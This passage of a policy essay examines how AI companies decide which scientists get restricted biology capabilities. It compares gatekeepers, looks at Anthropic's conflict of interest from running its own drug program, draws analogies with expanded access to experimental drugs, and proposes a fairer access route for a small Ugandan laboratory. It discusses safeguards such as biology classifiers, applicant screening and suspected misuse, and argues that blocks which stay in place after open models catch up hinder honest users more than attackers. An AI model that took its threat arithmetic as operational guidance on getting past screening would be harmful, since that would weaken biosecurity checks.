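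In biology, the most valuable defenders might be vaccine developers, public-health laboratories and companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI applies a similar idea in Rosalind Biodefense, which it calls "defensive acceleration", or making sure advanced AI gives an advantage to people who build society's defenses.

Defenders in biology start from a worse position than those in cybersecurity. A software company that finds a flaw can send a repair to millions of computers, but there is no quick repair for the human body. Moulange notes in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* that an attacker can choose among more than 1,500 known pathogens that infect humans, while defenders have to prepare for all of them and may need billions of vaccine doses. Defenders do have more money and better facilities, and can mostly work in the open. Still, Moulange concludes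 that technology that helps both sides equally is not enough. For example, a protein design tool that speeds up attackers and vaccine developers by the same amount may leave the public no safer.

Access also does little for an organization that cannot use it. Lawfare criticizes Anthropic and OpenAI for lacking a concrete plan to turn model access into better defenses for the organizations that need them most. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the US think tank IAPS, adds that companies choose partners without seeing the classified intelligence that governments have. It notes that the launch partners of Anthropic's Project Glasswing included 12 large technology firms, while federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seemed less involved.

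One answer is to share the results of a restricted model instead of the model itself. In cybersecurity, a government could use a powerful system to test other organizations' defenses for them. In biology, a public laboratory might use one to design candidate vaccines or antibodies at the request of smaller institutions. Few people would need access to the model, though the laboratory would have to decide which requests to handle first.

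Differential access is a stronger argument for exceptions than compassionate use, but it favors different people. A company that screens DNA orders would get access before a laboratory working on a rare disease because the company protects more people, even though the laboratory's patients may be as desperate as those who seek unapproved drugs.

### When open-weight models catch up

Restrictions on a company's own models lose much of their value once anyone can download an equally capable one. The developer of a downloadable model cannot recall it or keep its safeguards in place. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add in *Beyond the Binary* that users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident and that license terms forbidding misuse are hard to enforce. There is no common standard for such releases, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

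Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were still only months behind. No one can tell from this general gap when a particular dangerous capability will become public, because an open-weight model may match a closed one at programming and still do worse in virology, especially if its developer left viral data out of the training.

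Suppose an open-weight model will match a restricted capability in six months. A hostile user who gets approved then gains a head start of at most six months, and so does an approved vaccine developer. If the shorter period reduces the harm and the benefit in the same proportion, the limits in the numerical example do not change. A short head start therefore does not by itself justify a wider or narrower exception.

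Once the open-weight model is out, an attacker can run it in private without safeguards, while an honest hospital may lack the computers or staff to run it, or may have rules against doing so. If the company still blocks the same subject on its own model, the block hinders honest users more than attackers. Under Wybitul's proposal, a developer could prevent this by regularly testing open-weight models on each content category and relaxing the check once one of them gives answers as useful as its own model's. Developers would still need to restrict whatever the most advanced closed models could do that open ones could not.

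Differential access gives defenders time to prepare before attackers have a comparable model. Six months may be enough to repair important software or improve the screening of DNA orders, but it is too short to develop, test and manufacture most vaccines. The 100-day target set by CEPI, the vaccine funder, is still only a goal. A vaccine developer can use the head start to choose a design and begin testing, but attackers may have a comparable model long before anyone receives a dose.

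## Who decides, who is left out and what is recorded

Choosing scientists by how many people their work could protect requires a lot of judgment. AI companies currently make most of these choices, and they also write the rules and keep the records that outsiders would need to check their decisions.

### Four possible gatekeepers

A company, an independent panel, the applicant's own institution or the state could each decide who gets a restricted capability.

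| Gatekeeper | Expertise | Speed | Accountability | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Knows its model and safeguards best | Can approve or cut off a user within minutes | Answers mainly to customers and investors | OpenAI's terms provide none |
| Independent panel | Can include scientists, ethicists and patients | Met weekly in Janssen's pilot | Depends on who appoints and pays it | Possible, if the company agrees to be bound |
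| Applicant's institution | Knows the person and the project best | Slow where such requests are rare | Answers to managers who may want the approval | Internal at best |
| State | Has criminal records and classified intelligence | From hours to months | Answers to legislatures and courts | Usually available by law |

The company has the strongest technical claim to decide who gets access, because it knows what its next model can do and can see when an approved user starts asking about a different subject. But it has an incentive to favor large customers, because a five-person laboratory brings in far less money than a drug company and may take as much staff time to check. The public is also more likely to hear about a misused account than about a virologist the company turned away.

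Companies tend to reserve the final decision on access for themselves. Under the rules for its free research credits, Anthropic chooses recipients at its sole discretion, and its decisions are final. Such discretion is normal for a gift but harder to defend for a capability that a scientist may not be able to get elsewhere.

Janssen's panel judged requests without knowing who the patients were. A panel for AI access could likewise judge the scientific case from an anonymous summary, but someone else would have to vet the applicant, which requires knowing who they are. Capacity would be a bigger problem. At Janssen's pace of about three requests a week, 10,000 applications would take 64 years, so a panel could handle only appeals and difficult cases. If these made up 2 percent of the total, they would still take more than a year.

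An employer can judge whether a scientist needs access, as in pathogen licensing, but it wants the grants and publications that access could bring. It may also be dishonest, or refuse to sign for an honest researcher.

Only the state can search criminal records and classified intelligence, and the law usually lets people challenge its decisions. For example, scientists who fail the clearance for dangerous pathogens can ask for a review. But the order against Anthropic in June took effect within hours, on evidence that outsiders could not examine. A scientist whom the state rejects because of secret intelligence would also be unable to see the evidence or rebut it.

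These weaknesses are a reason to divide the work. The institution could confirm the project, the state could check the person, a panel could judge disputed cases, and the company could keep the power to suspend an account in an emergency. But each extra check rejects some honest applicants. If four bodies each approved 95 percent of honest applicants, and their mistakes were unrelated, only 81 percent would pass all four. Some of the others could get access on appeal.

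### When the gatekeeper has its own drug program

Anthropic decides which outside biologists get its strongest models, and also does biology itself. In June 2026 it announced that it would run preclinical drug programs for diseases that drug companies find financially unattractive. It has since built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026), a republished Reuters story. It also bought the startup Coefficient Bio, reportedly for about $400 million in stock, and added the chief executive of the drug company Novartis to its board.

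Unlike a drug company deciding on a compassionate use request for its own drug, Anthropic controls access to a research tool that other drug developers want. It could favor its own drug program by refusing or delaying a rival's access, or by learning from the rival's application and traffic. Its customers include Genentech, Bristol Myers Squibb and Novo Nordisk. Two people familiar with its efforts told Reuters that customers may worry about what it learns from competing work.

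The company also gets to use new models first. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a campaign that used Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview and produced binders for 14 of 15 targets. Most outside biologists could not have repeated it, because Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the public. Some head start is unavoidable, since a developer has to test a model before deciding who may use it.

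Anthropic told Reuters that it is not "competing with pharma and biotech companies" and that its biology laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*, infers that the company may license its discoveries to drug companies instead of selling drugs itself. Anthropic has promised to use stored traffic from its Mythos-class models only for safety.

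These replies should reassure a large drug company more than a university or a charity, because universities and charities do much of the existing work on diseases that industry neglects. As of September, it was unclear which diseases Anthropic was pursuing, so a small laboratory could not tell whether it was applying to a rival. Applicants for the free research credits also waive any claim based on similarity between their proposal and Anthropic's own work. Such waivers protect an organizer from applicants who wrongly believe it copied them, but leave applicants little recourse if it did.

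Anthropic could reduce the conflict of interest with fairly little effort by publishing a list of the diseases it works on, barring its drug staff from reading applications and traffic, and sending any application in the same field to outside reviewers. Without a record of refusals, outsiders could not detect whether Anthropic had treated a rival unfairly, so the case for these steps does not depend on evidence that it has.

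### Which patients get unapproved drugs

Expanded access has no income test, but a patient needs a doctor who knows the procedure and a hospital that can handle the paperwork. Insurers may also refuse to pay for the drug or related care. The FDA's counts do not show who is left out as a result. Its form for single patients records age, sex and medical history, but not race or income.

White patients with mpox in New York City got tecovirimat more often than Black patients. The Mayo Clinic's COVID-19 plasma program, which had simpler paperwork, enrolled Black and Hispanic patients at rates above their share of the population. The two diseases affected different groups, so the comparison does not prove that simpler paperwork narrows racial gaps.

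The type of hospital probably matters too, since doctors have no established routine to rely on where the ethics board rarely sees such requests. More than half of the community oncologists in the survey had never tried to use expanded access, though some may not have had a patient who needed it.

Congress has funded access to experimental drugs for one disease, ALS, also called motor neuron disease. It destroys the nerve cells that control movement, and many patients are too ill to join a trial. The Accelerating Access to Critical Therapies for ALS Act became law in December 2021 and authorized $100 million a year through fiscal year 2026. Part of the money pays for expanded access to drugs that small companies are testing in phase 3 trials, on condition that researchers study data from the patients who get them.

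A $45.1 million grant supported access to CNM-Au8, a liquid containing tiny gold crystals. The drug had already missed its main goal in a controlled trial. Another grant supported trehalose, a sugar that later missed its main goal too. The law removed cost as a reason for small companies to refuse patients, but patients still took drugs that had not been proven to work.

### What Anthropic's grants and free seats open

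Anthropic's three main offers to scientists also help with cost, but none of them automatically lifts the restrictions on biology.

| Offer | Who can get it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Free seats | Academic and nonprofit research groups, for 12 months | Restricted biology, and use of Claude through the group's own software |
| AI for Science credits | Adult researchers, except residents of excluded countries | Models that are not public |
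| Rare disease grants | Scientists and young biotech companies that applied by August 2, 2026 | Restricted biology, unless Anthropic grants an exemption |

Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* offers the free seats to a limited number of groups. Under the *Team plan for scientists terms*, groups pay standard rates for usage beyond their allowance. The discount does not cover the API, which a laboratory needs to run Claude inside its own programs, so a group that wants to automate the screening of thousands of molecules needs other funding.

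The credits can pay for such work. By October the program had 20 partner foundations, institutions and research groups around the world, according to Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026). But Anthropic lets grantees use only public models. Every application for credits goes through a biosecurity assessment, so a biologist who receives credits has already passed one check but still has to apply separately for Mythos. If the assessment is thorough, Anthropic could count it toward the Mythos application.

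The rules for the credits exclude legal residents of Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Sudan, Syria and three occupied regions of Ukraine. Sudan is among the countries worst affected by visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease that is usually fatal if untreated. A Sudanese laboratory studying the disease cannot get credits even for the ordinary models.

The rare disease grants come closest to an exception. Anthropic (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits over six months and said that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers "may be eligible for exemptions", but it gave no criteria for these. The announcement came out on July 20, so applicants had about two weeks to prepare a proposal.

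Ordinary models may still help these projects a lot. Anthropic says that getting from a confirmed genetic diagnosis to a treatment takes one to two years, much of it spent waiting for manufacturing slots, running safety studies one after another and assembling thousands of pages of documents. Claude can help draft the documents without designing any molecule. The Violet Research Institute, a small nonprofit that studies extremely rare diseases, already uses it to work through FDA guidance and draft filings.

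OpenAI's US-only academic plan for GPT-Rosalind is separate from ChatGPT Edu, so a laboratory whose university already pays for ChatGPT still has to apply. OpenAI's *Request access* describes GPT-Rosalind as a limited release and says that applicants OpenAI cannot accept now may be eligible later. Some applicants may therefore be rejected because places are limited rather than because of security concerns.

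Expanded access does not have to depend on account type. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* accepts applicants on individual paid plans, including Pro, so a self-employed security researcher can apply for looser cybersecurity safeguards. A self-employed biologist may not be eligible for the biology program. A mistaken approval in biology could do more harm, which may justify the difference.

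### How expanded access data have entered drug approvals

Regulators have sometimes used data from expanded access to approve a drug. Polak, van Rosmalen and Uyl-de Groot (2020) searched US and European approval documents up to 2018 and found 39 approvals in which regulators considered such data as evidence that the drug worked. In 13 of them, the data were the main evidence, nearly always for a rare disease.

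In 2015, for example, the FDA approved uridine triacetate, an antidote for overdoses of the cancer drug fluorouracil. Doctors had given it to 135 patients without a control group, many of them through emergency requests and expanded access. More than nine in ten of the overdose patients survived at least 30 days. Of 25 earlier overdose patients who received only supportive care, 21 died.

Smaller effects can also be evidence that a treatment works if the disease rarely improves by itself. In 2022 FDA gave accelerated approval to alpelisib for a group of rare disorders in which parts of the body overgrow, based on the medical records of patients in a compassionate use program. Growths shrank by at least a fifth in ten of the 37 patients in the main analysis. Plasma was much harder to judge this way, because most COVID-19 patients would have survived without it.

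In each case, someone recorded what happened to the patients and a regulator used the records. The FDA has not yet used such records for any drug supplied under the Right to Try Act.

### What an AI access program would need to publish

Outsiders would need six kinds of information to judge whether an AI program is fair, safe and useful.

| Information | What it would show | What the companies publish now |
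|---|---|---|
| Applications, by country and type of institution | Who knows about the program and can apply | No totals |
| Refusals, with the same breakdown | Whether some groups fail more often | No totals |
| Reasons for refusal, by category | Whether the obstacle is security, paperwork or capacity | No breakdown |
| Waiting times | Whether small applicants wait longer | No figures |
| Misuse found among approved users | Whether vetting works | No count, though Anthropic has described five cases of suspected misuse from before September |
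| Results obtained | Whether access helps research | Selected successes and partners' plans |

In August, Anthropic announced that it had enrolled its first participants in the biology program, but did not say how many. The rules for its free credits do a little more to record results. Grantees have to take part in surveys and interviews, and Anthropic may publish combined, anonymous findings. Anthropic could ask the same of participants in the verification program.

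Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. A detailed explanation of each refusal would help a hostile applicant prepare a better application, and a list of approved laboratories would show thieves whose passwords to steal. Publishing only yearly totals in broad categories avoids most of these risks. An access program with few applicants could combine categories so that nobody could identify any of them.

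The results of access are harder to report than refusals, because a laboratory with access to Mythos might have made the same discovery without it. The most capable laboratories are probably also the most likely to be approved. When a program has more suitable applicants than places, it could choose among them by lottery and follow both groups. Suppose that 30 of 100 laboratories with access reached animal tests within a year, compared with 20 of 100 without it. That difference could still be due to chance, but the same percentages with 400 laboratories in each group would be strong evidence that access helped.

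### A small laboratory under the present rules

Suppose six people at a university in Uganda want to design a protein that blocks an enzyme in the parasite that causes sleeping sickness, a deadly disease spread by tsetse flies. They know the parasite well but have little computing power and no lawyer.

The group can apply for Anthropic's free seats, and for credits if the university consents. Uganda is not an excluded country. Under either offer, the group's biology work would stay on Opus models. The deadline for the rare disease grants has passed, and they would not have helped anyway, because they cover genetic diseases and sleeping sickness is an infection. The group can try the Life Sciences Verification Program, but does not know whether the program still admits only US organizations.

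OpenAI's academic plan excludes the group because of its location. The ordinary route to GPT-Rosalind requires a business agreement. Trusted Access requires that someone monitor use and that the applicant promise to cover damages without limit. Rosalind Biodefense is free and open worldwide, but a drug for a long-established parasitic disease may not count as defense against epidemics or biological attacks.

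The laboratory could therefore get free help with reading papers and analyzing data, but it might not find anyone willing to consider its request for restricted help with the design. If Anthropic turned it down, the laboratory could not tell whether the reason was its country, its size, a security concern or an Anthropic project on the same disease.

### The same laboratory under a fairer design

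A fairer program would change how the group qualifies without giving it unrestricted access.

1. An established research institute or funder in the region acts as host. It confirms the group's identity and work, provides the person who monitors use, and answers security alarms.
2. The group submits its plan with examples of blocked requests and the fallback model's answers, to show what it is missing.
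3. The company checks the risk of misuse. If it works on the same disease, outside reviewers make the decision.
4. The group gets an answer within 30 days. A refusal names a broad reason, and the group can appeal once to someone who did not take part in the decision.
5. Approval covers one project on the company's servers. A public or charitable fund pays for the model and the host's work, much as ACT for ALS pays for access to drugs.
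6. At renewal the group reports what it did and found, including failures, and the company adds the case to its yearly totals.

The host would have to be independent enough to report the group's mistakes. It would also see unpublished research, so it should not work on the same drug as the group. Some regions have few institutes that could do this, and a single host might become another gatekeeper that favors some applicants over others. Letting applicants choose between two or three hosts would help.

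### What the fairer design costs in security

Distant institutions are harder to check, and a state weapons program could set up a small laboratory as a front. Suppose that the new route attracts 500 legitimate applicants and that hostile applicants are as rare as in the earlier example (one in 10,000). Suppose also that the screen stops only 70 percent of hostile applicants, instead of 90 percent, and still rejects 5 percent of legitimate ones. It then admits 475 legitimate applicants and an expected 0.015 hostile ones. Under these assumptions, access through this route does more good than harm only if a hostile user's expected harm is less than about 32,000 times the benefit to a legitimate user, compared with 95,000 times for the main program.

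If laboratories with few other resources gained three times as much from access, the limit would return to 95,000. But if attackers learned that this was the easiest way in and became ten times as common among applicants, the limit would fall from 32,000 to about 3,200. The fairer route therefore needs tighter restrictions on what approved users can do, even though it is meant to admit more of them.

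Appeals and published reasons also have drawbacks. A hostile applicant could use a refusal to find out which part of a false story failed, so the company should give only broad reasons and may sometimes have to withhold even those. It should also be able to suspend an account before hearing an appeal, so an honest laboratory could lose weeks to a false alarm.

The narrow scope does the most to contain the risk, but it also limits the research. The Ugandan group would get help with its parasite's enzymes but not with viruses, and it would have to apply again if its work extended to viruses.
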